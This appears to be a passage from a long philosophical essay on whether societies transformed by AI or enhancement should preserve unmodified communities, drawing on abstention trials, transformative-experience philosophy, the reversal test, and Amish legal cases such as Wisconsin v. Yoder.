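Paying people to stop using AI for a while is much cheaper than maintaining an unmodified community. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a 28-day trial of chatbot use that had no group without a chatbot, which its researchers list among the things they would change. Zhao, Wang and colleagues have since tested abstention in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked the users' accounts for messages sent from other devices.

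Those who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. They also saw more people in person. Some asked relatives or colleagues for help they usually got from ChatGPT, such as recipes. Their mood, general well-being and working hours didn't measurably change. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they could use AI again.

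This is fairly good evidence that ordinary AI use displaces some human contact, because people were chosen at random to abstain. But everyone knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. About 14 percent of the two-week group and 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, and nearly a fifth of those who stayed in the two-week group broke the rules. The volunteers had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer the most dependent users might refuse.

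METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into that refusal. In early 2025 it had found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. That August it began a second experiment, again choosing at random which tasks programmers could use AI for. This time more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks he or she was assigned to do without AI.

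In the new data, AI now appeared to save time, 18 percent for programmers who had been in the first experiment and 4 percent for new recruits, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the people and tasks that gained most were missing from the data. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some programmers may have refused because of the lower pay.

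METR's difficulty is a good argument for the valley. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to recruit anyone willing to give it up, but the valley's residents already live without it. Zhao and colleagues also expect non-users to become scarce, which would make studies of new users harder. They recommend asking existing users to abstain instead, which works as long as enough of them agree.

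People who give up AI temporarily also can't replace people who never started. A woman who gives it up for two weeks grew up with it, works with people who use it and knows she will get it back. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares such short experiments to studying diet by measuring a single meal. It recommends following large groups for years and taking advantage of changes in policy or in the AI systems. Zhao and colleagues found that loneliness fell more among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, which may mean that some effects build up slowly.

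A staggered rollout could capture more of these. Suppose a country plans to introduce AI tutors in forty towns but can equip only two a year. If a lottery decides the order, the towns still waiting serve as a comparison for those that have started, and nobody has to refuse the tutors permanently. The last towns would wait nearly twenty years, long enough to compare whole childhoods. That wait would be reasonable for tutors of uncertain value but cruel for a cancer drug that worked.

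People in the waiting towns might change their behaviour because they know the tutors are coming. Parents might move, or schools might stop hiring teachers. *Distributional Difference-in-Differences Models with Multiple Time Periods* (2024) notes that in such cases a group that never gets the treatment can be a more reliable comparison. Researchers could therefore check the results from the waiting towns against a valley with no plans to adopt the tutors. They could then check the results from the valley with short randomised trials, much as Stein and colleagues used mice to check what they had seen in children.

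Even when nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can compare ways of using it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) suggests comparing people who use AI about the same amount but divide the thinking with it differently, for example in who checks the answers. This comparison may be more useful to someone designing an AI tutor than knowing how children in the valley are doing. But if every way of using AI did the same harm, all the groups would show it equally, and researchers could mistake it for normal, as Kehoe did with lead.

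## Would unmodified people's moral judgement deserve special weight?

Comparing the city with the valley might show that city people are lonelier, but it would not show whether they are wrong to have stopped minding their loneliness. Somebody has to judge that, and the people who know transformed life best have also been changed by it.

Suppose the city gets rid of jealousy, the distress people feel when they may lose someone's love to a rival. Doctors edit it out of embryos and treat willing adults. (Real jealousy surely depends on many genes and on upbringing, so an actual edit would be much messier.) Forty years later, 95 percent of city people approve of the change. Partners no longer search each other's phones, and nobody kills out of jealousy. When a woman tells her husband that she is leaving him for a colleague, he helps her pack. People in the valley are appalled because they think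 he can't have loved her much, while city people think he loved her enough to want her to be happy.

### When a change alters its judges

City people vastly outnumber those in the valley, who have never lived without jealousy. The argument for listening to the valley anyway has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A transformation may alter the faculties people use to judge it, such as their emotions and their sense of what matters.
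2. People whose faculties it has altered will then tend to approve of it whether or not it was a mistake.
3. Approval that would have come either way is poor evidence that the change was good.
4. So some judges should remain whose faculties the transformation did not alter.

The first premise isn't true of every enhancement. An implant that helps people remember names probably doesn't change their view of marriage. A city resident who has that implant but declined the jealousy treatment is as unaltered a judge of that treatment as anyone in the valley.

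The argument also explains why a society may not notice value drift, even if nobody deceives or coerces its members. In the regime MacAskill imagines, rulers design citizens who will approve of them. The city's parents had kinder motives, but they too determined how their children would feel before anyone could ask the children.

People can also come to accept something just by getting used to it. Roache and Savulescu (2016), in *Enhancing Conservatism*, think that people who dislike enhancement would probably warm to it if they kept meeting enhanced people, even if enhancement were wrong. They give the example of Raymond Vande Wiele, who objected to in vitro fertilisation (IVF) so strongly that he sabotaged a colleague's attempt at it. A decade later he was co-director of an IVF clinic. Most people today would probably say his later view was better, so a change in someone's standards doesn't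 show that those standards have got worse.

Some invented numbers show how little either side's opinion may be worth. Suppose the edit is as likely to be a mistake as not. If 95 percent approval was almost certain after a good edit and nearly as likely after a bad one, say with chances of 0.95 and 0.90, then hearing of it raises the chance that the edit was good from 50 to only 51 percent. The same reasoning applies to the valley's objection:

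chance of a mistake = m / (m + g)

Here m is the chance that the valley's people would object to a mistake, and g is the chance that they would object to a good change. If they dislike nearly everything the city does, m might be 0.9 and g 0.8, and their objection raises the chance that this change is a mistake to 53 percent. If they had accepted most of the city's earlier changes, such as an edit that prevents an inherited form of blindness, and objected only to this one, g might be 0.3. With m still at 0.9, their objection would raise the chance of a mistake to 75 percent.

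The argument therefore also needs the premise that unmodified people can tell good changes from bad ones, which being unmodified doesn't guarantee. The valley people's judgement deserves special weight if they object to some changes and not others, and their objections turn out to be right fairly often. Outsiders can check whether the objections were right only for changes whose results both sides agree about.

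### Choosing what nobody can imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul has an influential account of choices that change the person who makes them. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) imagines someone deciding whether to become a vampire. No human knows what that is like. The vampires all recommend it, but they are reputed to be manipulative, and Dracula's bite may have distorted what they want.

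Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches people something they could learn only by having it and also changes what they most care about. Having a first child can do both, while trying a new food usually does only the first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian. Some people say the fruit smells like dead rats, but that description doesn't tell anyone how it tastes.

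People usually choose between two lives by picturing each. Before a transformative experience, they can't picture the life it leads to. Afterwards they can, but they assess it with preferences the experience gave them. Adults in the city who took the jealousy treatment were in this position. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) adds that many such experiences build up over long periods. The account could therefore also apply to people who hand their decisions to AI one at a time, without ever making one overall choice to do so.

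Paul's account supports the suspicion that city people's approval proves little. But it casts almost as much doubt on the judgement of the valley people, who don't know what love without jealousy is like. When they picture the husband helping his wife pack, they may imagine a jealous man hiding his pain or a cold man who feels none, when he may be neither.

Several philosophers think Paul exaggerates how little people can know beforehand. Elizabeth Harman, for example, argues that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what being a parent is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can often learn enough from similar experiences to choose rationally about a new one. The valley's people have some evidence of this sort, since a few are hardly jealous, and most can remember an old attachment that no longer makes them jealous.

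In another example from the same three philosophers, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, everyone who looks inside a mystery box has a good experience but can't say what it was like. The philosophers conclude that it would be rational to look. Paul replies that people making a major life choice want to base it on what their life will be like, and they can't learn that from other people's ratings. The altered-judge argument suggests a different worry, that if looking inside also changes what people count as good, their unanimous praise is much weaker evidence than it seems.

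Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes that people facing such choices should combine the preferences of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight. Paul objects that this treats a person's future self as somebody else. The objection is weaker for a society, because later generations are other people. Pettigrew's approach would count the preferences of both those who chose the edit and those who grew up with it, so neither group's standards would decide the matter alone. But somebody would still have to choose the weights and compare the strength of a jealous person's preferences with that of an edited person's.

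### Keeping what already has value

The valley's people might refuse the edit even if they knew it would make them happier. They could appeal to Cohen (2011), who in *Rescuing conservatism* defends a bias "in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it.

Cohen thinks people can value a thing as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it contains. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate this with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could have made an even more beautiful *Eve*, but only by destroying *David* for its rare material. On Cohen's view, he should have left *David* alone. People can also value a thing because of their connection with it. For example, a bride may keep her wedding dress even when she could have a finer one.

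Cohen applied this to envy, which is similar to jealousy. He would not want geneticists to remove all of humanity's bad traits, partly because these are "part of the package that makes human beings the particular valuable creatures" people cherish. The valley's people could say the same about jealousy and about their way of life in the valley, which already exists and has value.

This is a good reason to keep the valley, but it doesn't make the valley's people better judges of the city. As Pugh and colleagues point out, the bias depends on what exists at the time. If Michelangelo had gone ahead, *Eve* would have deserved protection too. After forty years, the city's way of loving also exists and has value, so Cohen's view gives city people some reason not to bring jealousy back, just as it gives valley people some reason to keep what they have.

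Pugh and colleagues don't think Cohen's view rules out enhancement in general. Cohen thought justice always outweighs the bias, so if jealous men mostly hurt women, justice might require the edit. Some enhancements also preserve something valuable. In one of their examples, Charles has pathological envy that is wrecking his marriage to Charlotte, and he takes a drug to reduce it after therapy hasn't helped. He is trying to save an existing marriage, and wanting someone you love to improve isn't disloyal.

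Changes can also respect what is already there. Pugh and colleagues use one of Cohen's examples, All Souls College in Oxford. The college installed electricity without losing its identity, but a glass tower in its main quad would damage that identity even if the builders took decades. They call changes like the installation of electricity "organic", but admit that the idea is hard to define. Whether a change is organic seems to depend on whether people still feel connected to the history of what has changed.

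Charles's drug passes this test easily, and he isn't trying to remove envy from humanity. The city's edit does much worse because it removes an emotion from a whole population within a generation. A city child who reads *Othello* might not understand why anyone dies. Under Cohen's view, as Pugh and colleagues limit it, the city could treat people whose jealousy is ruining their lives but should hesitate before editing every embryo.

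Other philosophers accept many of Cohen's examples but explain them differently. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, notes that people who judge actions only by their results can count a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, starts from the fact that people grow attached to things and that breaking the attachment hurts. If Quigley is right, the reason to keep jealousy weakens as the people attached to it die, but it would remain as strong as ever in the valley, where people would still be attached to it.

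### Why should today's level be right?

Valley residents may also object simply because they are used to jealousy. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) suspect that much opposition to enhancement comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. They cite a survey of California electricity customers. Among customers with reliable service, 60 percent preferred to keep it, while 6 percent chose a cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers who already had the less reliable service, 58 percent preferred to keep it, and only 6 percent chose the more reliable one at a higher price.

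Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. If people say that changing a trait in one direction would have bad results, and they think changing it in the other direction would be bad too, they should explain why the present level is best. A trait can usually take many values, and a small change either way would make things worse at only a few of them, so it would be a surprising coincidence if people were already at one of those few.

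The valley's people would presumably not want to be twice as jealous. They could defend their current level in several ways. Jealousy may have helped their ancestors keep their mates, but Bostrom and Ord point out that evolution favours reproduction, not happiness. Changing it would disrupt laws and customs, but only once, while the benefits would last. The best defence is that change is risky, because nobody knows what else depends on jealousy. Bostrom and Ord reply that risk counts against a change only if the expected harm from surprises exceeds the expected benefit.

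That reply works better for reducing jealousy slightly than for eliminating it. Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote that their test is less decisive about large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely to contain the best one. The valley's people could agree that everyone should be a third less jealous and still object to eliminating jealousy.

To deal with costs and risks, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. It could be applied to jealousy by imagining that a chemical gets into the water and makes everyone more jealous, so doctors give people a permanent treatment that brings them back to normal. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, which will leave everyone less jealous than before. Anyone who thinks the government should not add more of the chemical to prevent this has a strong reason to favour reducing jealousy in the first place.

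The people answering still feel an ordinary amount of jealousy, because the treatment has only cancelled out the chemical. If they decline to add more of the chemical, nobody can attribute their choice to an altered mind. This makes the double reversal test a better reply to the altered-judge argument than any survey of the city. But these people would still have to predict what being less jealous is like, and the test gives a clear answer only if they agree. Some valley residents might well want the chemical back if all their jealousy were about to disappear.

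Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that Bostrom and Ord need to restate the test and that it is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. Clarke also thinks they overlook one way opponents of a change can meet the demand for an explanation.

Clarke criticises a thought experiment in which Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. Bostrom and Ord say that the tribe could not have foreseen art, humour or science, and that people today may be just as unable to foresee what greater intelligence would bring. Clarke agrees that the tribe would probably have gained longer lives, but sees no good reason to think it would have become happier, because people in simple pre-industrial communities seem at least as happy as those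 in modern societies.

The example also has the problem that the altered-judge argument describes. The people who judge the change worthwhile are modern humans, who love art and science partly because of it. They may be right, but they would probably say so even if they were wrong.

### Who has known both conditions?

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the better of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer. If a pig disagrees with Socrates about the good life, the pig knows only its own side of the question. City people could use this test to argue against giving the valley's judgement special weight. Many older city residents have lived both with and without jealousy, and most of them approve of the edit, while nobody in the valley has lived without jealousy.

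But Mill did not accept everyone who had tried both as a competent judge, because a judge has to remain capable of both. He knew that people sometimes give up the higher pleasures they loved when they were young, and he thought they did so because they had lost the capacity to enjoy them. Treated adults in the city can remember jealousy but can no longer feel it, so their memory of why it mattered may have faded. Their children have never felt it. By Mill's standard, almost nobody in either place is fully competent to judge.

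City people could reply that losing a capacity sometimes improves a person's judgement. A man in a jealous rage is a poor judge of his wife's conduct, and perhaps of jealousy too. Adults don't ask children whether growing up is a mistake, although growing up changes nearly everything a person cares about. Roache and Savulescu go further and imagine an enhancement that makes people wiser and more humble, which are qualities that critics of enhancement say they want to protect. If it worked, the enhanced people would be the better judges, but it would be hard to know that it had worked without taking their word for it.

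A reversible treatment would increase the number of competent judges. Suppose a drug suppresses jealousy for a year. Volunteers from the valley could take it and say what they think of it during the year and again some months after stopping. If they approve only while they are on the drug, the drug probably accounts for their approval. If they still approve once their jealousy has returned, it probably doesn't, and the city's case becomes much stronger. If they disapprove both times, people in the city should worry.

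This would not reproduce a lifetime without jealousy, and volunteers would be more curious than most people. But it would be better evidence than the city's approval or the valley's disgust. It also gives the city a practical reason to want unmodified neighbours, because people edited as embryos couldn't restore their jealousy by stopping a drug.

### Why ask today's humans?

Unmodified people have often been wrong about moral change. Most Europeans in 1700 would have condemned legal divorce, votes for women and equal rights for atheists. If their descendants had kept a village of people with those views and obeyed its judgements, few of these changes would have happened. All three count as value drift, so drift can be moral progress as well as decline, and we can't tell which it is from the disapproval of earlier people.

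How a moral change came about may help show whether it was an improvement. Campaigners for women's suffrage persuaded many people who had grown up opposing it. Those people heard arguments, met women who wanted the vote, and changed their minds using the faculties they already had. Much of the support for the city's edit, by contrast, came from people born with it, who have never been able to feel what it removed. Approval from people a change hasn't altered is stronger evidence in its favor. City people should therefore be reassured if some valley residents spend time among them and come to approve of the edit, and more worried if none ever do.

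Argument and alteration are two ends of a range. Schools and newspapers also shape what people feel, and Vande Wiele may have come round to IVF partly because he got used to it. In the experiment on moral values described earlier, brief conversations with a chatbot still had effects two weeks later. AI that talks to people every day could fall almost anywhere on that range.

Even so, why should people of the 2020s be the standard? They already differ from people of 1700, and their descendants may find some of their views shameful, perhaps those on the treatment of animals. Anyone who thinks moral judgement was worse in 1700 and will be worse in 2300 has to explain why it is best now. This argument applies Bostrom and Ord's challenge to dates instead of levels of a trait.

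Cohen would answer that today's humans matter because "they are us". Critics such as Peter Singer see favouring one's own species as a prejudice similar to racism. In *Bio-Conservatism, Partiality, and The Human Nature Objection to Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) look for a better basis for favouring humans. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who thinks people may favour a group if its members share a history that has produced something good. Former SS comrades owe each other no loyalty, because the history they share is evil. Hurka's account could justify caring about today's humans and helping them to survive. It would not follow that their moral judgement deserves special weight, because people can love their grandparents without thinking them the best judges of a new law.

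A better answer is that today's humans can serve as a reference point without being the best judges, as long as they are unaltered in the respect under dispute. They are also the only unaltered people a society about to transform itself can consult in person. People from 1700 left letters and laws, but nobody can ask them a new question. The reference point may still shift, because an unmodified community's values can change.

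The city would learn more from a varied group of communities than from one valley. If a Catholic village, a secular farming commune and a Muslim town all objected to the edit, their objection would be harder to attribute to one tradition. If only the Catholic village objected, the reason might be its doctrine of marriage. The group should also include city people who declined the treatment and people who took a reversible drug and then stopped. Isolated peoples would add the most variety, but asking them would end their isolation.

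### Veto, vote or testimony

Unmodified people could have three kinds of influence over what the city does. With a veto, they could block a change or force the city to undo it. With a vote, they would share in the decision. If they gave testimony, city people would have to hear and answer their objections, but would then decide for themselves.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a veto that seems defensible. A young Russian socialist will one day inherit a large estate and fears losing his ideals by then. He signs a document that gives the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also asks her to regard him as no longer existing if he loses those ideals. Her veto has some authority because he gave it to her. A city could similarly give the valley a veto before editing anyone.

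After forty years, that veto would mostly restrict people who had never agreed to it. It would also be worthwhile only if people in the valley were right far more often than people in the city, and the altered-judge argument doesn't show that they would be. Cohen's view doesn't support a veto either, because the bias he defends can be outweighed by other values and also protects the city's existing way of life. People in the valley should be able to refuse the treatment for themselves, but that follows from their right to opt out, not from any special insight.

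Giving valley residents an equal vote would be fair if the valley belongs to the same country, but with one resident for every ten thousand people, their votes would hardly ever affect the outcome. Residents would need a thousand votes each to hold about 9 percent of the total. That would be reasonable only if each was a much better judge than a city resident, and it would give politicians and companies a strong motive to win over the valley.

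The arguments best support treating valley residents' moral judgement as testimony, which can be useful even if they are often wrong. City people would only have to accept that the residents might notice something the edit has made hard to see, not that they are wiser. For this testimony to carry special weight, the city would have to do more than let residents complain. It could promise to answer publicly any objection that several different communities share, and to open a new inquiry if it has no good answer.

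Paul's account also suggests a limit to this. A valley resident can't make someone born without jealousy understand how it feels, any more than a description can convey the taste of durian. But the resident could raise a good objection without relying on that feeling, by asking whether city people still grieve when a husband or wife dies and whether they notice when they are neglecting someone. City people still care about both, so if the edit had dulled these responses, they would have a reason to regret it by their own standards.

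The city should ask for this testimony early. Before the edit, an objection from several communities could justify a few years' delay and a trial of the reversible drug, and little would be lost if the objection turned out to be wrong. In the first decades after the edit, older people in the city could still explain to the young what valley residents meant. Once those older people had died, valley residents might be describing a loss that nobody in the city could recognise.

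## Does keeping such communities wrong the people in them?

Valley residents are useful to city dwellers who ask them what the city may have lost, to researchers who compare the two places, and to planners who want experienced farmers in reserve. All of these people have a reason to hope the residents stay as they are, and a resident might well find that sinister.

Residents could complain that the city uses them as a means to its own knowledge or insurance; that officials withhold useful things from them, supposedly for their own good; or that the arrangement traps people who would rather leave. Adults who move to the valley knowing all this have much less to complain about than people who grew up there, but their consent doesn't answer every complaint.

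### People as means

Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to treat people merely as means, which doesn't rule out all use of other people. Anyone who buys bread uses the baker, but the baker agreed to the sale and has his own reasons for making it. By contrast, from 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed several hundred Black men with syphilis in Alabama to see how the disease progressed. It misled them about their treatment and kept penicillin from them long after doctors knew it worked. Those men were an untreated comparison group, and some people want the valley to be one too.

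Researchers can also study a community decently. *From Genotype to Phenotype*, a genetics paper, describes a programme that has studied the Amish of Lancaster County since 1993 and has screened about 6,500 adults for risk factors for heart disease, diabetes and osteoporosis. The Amish are unusually useful to geneticists because church families kept such good records that nearly everyone fits into one family tree of 14 generations. But the participants in the paper were all adults who gave written consent, and they presumably didn't stay Amish for the sake of the research.

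The valley's researchers would need residents to keep refusing AI as well as give blood samples. Suppose the city pays for the valley's hospital and buys its crops above the market price, on condition that AI stays out. Unlike consent to a blood test, which covers an afternoon, consent to this arrangement would get harder to withdraw every year, as more of the valley's income came to depend on it. Even a resident who joined as an adult may find after twenty years that if she changed her mind, her neighbours would lose their hospital.

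So free adult membership removes this wrong only if residents can change their minds without losing their livelihood. One way to check is to ask what the city would do if they voted to accept AI medicine. If it would stop the money the next day, it has mainly been paying for data. Continuing to support them while they adjusted would show that it has been treating them as fellow citizens who were also useful.

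### Withholding benefits, and forcing them

A community may lack an AI clinic because its residents turned one down, or because outside officials refused to allow one that the residents wanted. Only the officials' refusal is paternalistic. Even if the residents joined as adults, the refusal isn't justified, because joining a community doesn't mean agreeing to whatever outsiders later decide for it. Even the Ordnung, the code that Amish adults agree to follow, consists of rules that their own church makes and can change.

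It can also be paternalistic to press benefits on people who refuse them. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI could do, Amodei (2024) worried that people "least able to make good decisions" might opt out of the technologies that would improve their decisions. The gap between them and everyone else would then keep growing and could create a "dystopian underclass". Fear of this outcome might tempt outsiders to press the technologies on them.

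The process he fears could begin when a man turns down an AI adviser because he has misunderstood what it does. Without it he takes out a bad loan and picks a poor school for his son, so he has less money and less reason to trust anyone when the next offer comes. After twenty years his neighbours are far ahead of him, and his son starts out at a disadvantage.

This could happen to people who refuse alone, out of fear or bad information, but it fits an organised community less well. The Amish refuse technologies after watching other people use them for decades, and Cory Anderson, a demographer, told Penn State that they live to 81.2 on average, a few years longer than other Americans. They use modern hospitals and mostly avoid tobacco, so refusing cars and televisions may have nothing to do with how long they live. Still, they seem able to manage their own lives.

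It also matters who decides what a good decision is. If AI advisers have shaped the judges' standards, the altered-judge problem applies to their verdict on people who refuse such advisers. And some decisions are worse without being mistakes. A couple might prefer to choose their child's school themselves, knowing that an adviser would probably choose better, because they want it to be their choice.

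Amodei has since made a similar point, in his remark about people wanting to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The remark suggests that he wouldn't treat every refusal as a failure of judgement. But he doesn't withdraw his earlier worry about people who fall behind without meaning to, either there or in denying that he favours surrendering human free will.

People who refuse the technology become an underclass when they or their children can no longer join those who accepted it. The best response to this worry is to keep offering the technology, explain it honestly and let people accept it late. Children are the hardest case because they can end up in the underclass without having refused anything.

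### How open must a child's future be?

In 1980 the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that adults can violate some of a child's rights years before the child is able to use them. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the pavement, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated the right to do so later. Feinberg called these "rights-in-trust" and grouped them under the child's "right to an open future". On this view, parents who leave a daughter fit for only one way of life have taken away choices she would have had as an adult.

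Feinberg sometimes wrote as though children should have as many options as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* gives several objections, including that a child who trains hard enough to become a concert violinist gives up other careers, and that nobody harms a child by failing to teach every instrument in the orchestra. The entry supports a more modest standard, under which a child should grow up with enough independence of mind and enough real options to make reasonable choices.

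The philosopher Joseph Millum doubts that Feinberg's argument can support even this. In *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, he points out that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now. If Amitabh lends Bailu his pen today, it doesn't matter that he would refuse tomorrow. A small child hasn't yet made any such decision, so there is none to respect. The example of the legs doesn't help much either, because cutting them off would be wrong even if the baby were never going to walk. A modest standard may still be right, but deciding which options count requires other moral reasons. In *No right to an open future*, Millum (2025) concludes that such a right adds nothing useful to the child's interests and more familiar rights.

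He seems to be right that the phrase can't settle how much parents owe their children. It can't even settle whether the problem lies with parents in the valley or in the city. Valley parents close an option for good when they decline an enhancement that works only on embryos, and so do city parents when they edit out jealousy, because their children will never know the feeling that *Othello* is about. If children had a right to the greatest possible number of options, both sets of parents would violate it.

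Some philosophers would restrict all parents much more. The Stanford entry describes Matthew Clayton's view that parents may not enrol children in any general doctrine about how to live, religious or not. Other liberals reply that growing up inside one tradition teaches children steadfastness, which adults need to run their own lives. Nearly every conscientious family in both places would break Clayton's rule. A more useful test is whether a child will reach adulthood healthy, able to think about the alternatives and able to leave.

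### Three fathers in Green County

Feinberg wrote in response to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), which concerned three Amish families in Green County, Wisconsin. State law required children to attend school until age 16. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy kept their children at home after eighth grade, when Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller were 15 and Vernon Yutzy was 14. Their lawyer proposed a compromise used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers attended an Amish vocational school for three hours a week. The state superintendent rejected it, and the county court fined each father $5.

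The Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. It accepted expert testimony that high school would expose the children to hostile values in adolescence and might eventually destroy the Amish community. It also thought one or two more years of school would add little for children preparing for Amish life, since they would go on learning farm and household work. The Court therefore required Wisconsin to show in more detail what harm an exemption would do, and found that the state hadn't done so.

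Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion contains an early version of the case for a reference point. Burger wrote that medieval religious orders had preserved important values of Western civilisation by isolating themselves, and he warned against assuming that today's majority is right and the Amish are wrong. But he used this as a reason to leave the Amish alone, not as a reason for Wisconsin to preserve their communities in case it needed them.

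The opinion also offers less protection than the valley's residents might want. Burger wrote that a personal and philosophical refusal, like Henry Thoreau's retreat to Walden Pond, would not qualify for it. Residents who refused AI for secular reasons therefore couldn't rely on *Yoder*. Burger also wrote that the state may limit the power of parents, even those acting on religious grounds, if their decisions endanger a child's health or safety.

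Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part because the Court had considered only the interests of the parents and the state. He agreed with the ruling for Frieda Yoder's father, since Frieda had testified that she left school because of her own religion. But nobody had asked the other two children, Barbara and Vernon, what they wanted. Either might have wanted to be "a pianist or an astronaut or an oceanographer", and Douglas wanted new hearings to find out. He thought asking Amish children would not be hard, since a survey had counted only 256 of school age in the whole state. The majority answered that Wisconsin had never claimed the children disagreed with their parents, and it left open what should happen if one did.

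Justice Byron White joined the majority but found the question close. He reasoned that eight grades gave Amish children the basic literacy they needed to survive in modern society, and said the case would be very different if their religion forbade all schooling. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, reports with some surprise that Feinberg agreed with White. Feinberg thought two more years of school made little difference to the child but might decide whether the sect survived. Bandman sides with Douglas and asks how many teenagers who stop at eighth grade ever go back, since missing those two years may end any real chance of college for some of them.

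White's reasoning would support the valley less than it supported the Amish. In a transformed future, knowing how to question an AI system and notice its mistakes may be as basic as reading was in 1972. If the valley taught neither skill, it would be more like the sect White said he might have ruled against.

Douglas's remedy also has a weakness, as one of Bandman's own examples shows. Martin, 14, had a cleft palate and a harelip. His father believed in mental healing and refused surgery, and Martin agreed with him. A judge who asked Martin would have learned mostly what he had heard at home. A child's wishes can't carry much weight until the child has seen something of the alternative.

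### From high school to vaccines

According to Canopy Forum's *Yoder's Rumspringa* (2026), it was unclear for decades how much *Yoder* had changed American law. In 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, in which parents wanted to take their young children out of lessons that used storybooks contrary to their religion. The Court held that *Yoder* applies beyond school attendance. If a law interferes with a child's religious upbringing as the law in *Yoder* did, the government needs an exceptionally strong justification, even if the law applies equally to everyone.

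The Court then told a federal appeals court to reconsider an Amish case. New York had ended its religious exemption from school vaccination in 2019, after the country's worst measles outbreak in more than 25 years. The state later fined three Amish schools a total of $118,000 for admitting unvaccinated pupils. In the Second Circuit's *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), the parents argued that vaccination burdened them more than any storybook could, because they couldn't undo an injection the way they could counter a story at home.

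On 30 June 2026 the judges again ruled for New York. They thought the kind of burden mattered, not how heavy it was, and a vaccine rule doesn't teach children anything or ask them to profess a belief. They also didn't think isolation made the Amish safe, since a school where almost nobody is vaccinated is the kind of cluster the state feared. Another appeals court had reached a similar conclusion about West Virginia's law earlier in the year. A week after the New York ruling, California's lawyers cited it in the California Attorney General's *Citation of Supplemental Authority* (2026), filed with a court that had heard a similar case in April.

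These rulings let a government require medicine that protects other people. A cancer drug designed by AI protects only the patient, so the rulings alone would not let the city treat a valley child against the parents' wishes. Burger's exception for health and safety would be a better basis. Another might be Feldman's argument, in *Vaccination and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2021), that children may have their own right to be vaccinated, whatever their parents believe. A child who dies at six, whether of measles or leukaemia, never has an adult's options.

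*Mahmoud* might strengthen the case of religious parents who object to AI tutors. A tutor that talks to a six-year-old all day about what is fair or kind is much more like the storybooks in that case than like a vaccine.

### Is it enough that people may leave?

Many liberals tolerate strict communities on the condition that members can leave. The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas goes further than most and would let a group run its own affairs, even in ways most liberals dislike, as long as its members are free to leave. Members who would lose a great deal by leaving may be unwise to go, but on this view they are still free to do so. The view appeals partly because a state that policed every community to make leaving easy would need a great deal of power over how people live.

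Susan Moller Okin (2002), in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny*, replied that the people with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to. In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young and learn to put family first. A formal right to leave is of little use to a woman with five children and no money who has never lived anywhere else. Many such women also want to stay and be treated better, which a right to leave achieves only if the threat of losing members forces the group to change.

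In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) concedes that the right to exit depends on the character of the group, the status of the person leaving and the society they would enter. This makes the two views closer than they first appear, though it doesn't commit Kukathas to paying for anyone's exit.

Courts have begun to recognise a right to leave a religious community. Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*, defines it as the ability both to leave a religious community and to join another of one's choosing. *Yoder* recognised such a right, but no court squarely held that the US Constitution protects it until 2022. That year, a California court refused to make a former Scientologist take future disputes to Scientology's own arbitrators, because doing so would have bound members to the faith permanently. Courts have been less willing to protect former members financially. In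 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada denied expelled Hutterites any share of their colony's property, although colony members own nothing of their own.

### Why do so many Amish stay?

The Amish do well by Kukathas's standard. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* estimates that on average at least 85 percent of Amish children join the church as young adults. They are baptized in late adolescence, and someone who never joins breaks no promise. Anderson's data, which cover about 263,000 Amish people, also show that roughly 85 percent stay, and he thinks even fewer have left in recent years. In 1972, Douglas cited higher losses, with 30 percent leaving one Pennsylvania church and reports of up to 50 percent elsewhere.

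Many Amish teenagers must also know someone who has left. The average Amish woman has about six children. If each child had a 15 percent chance of leaving, independently of the others, about 62 percent of families with six children would have at least one leave. The real share is likely to be lower, because siblings probably influence one another.

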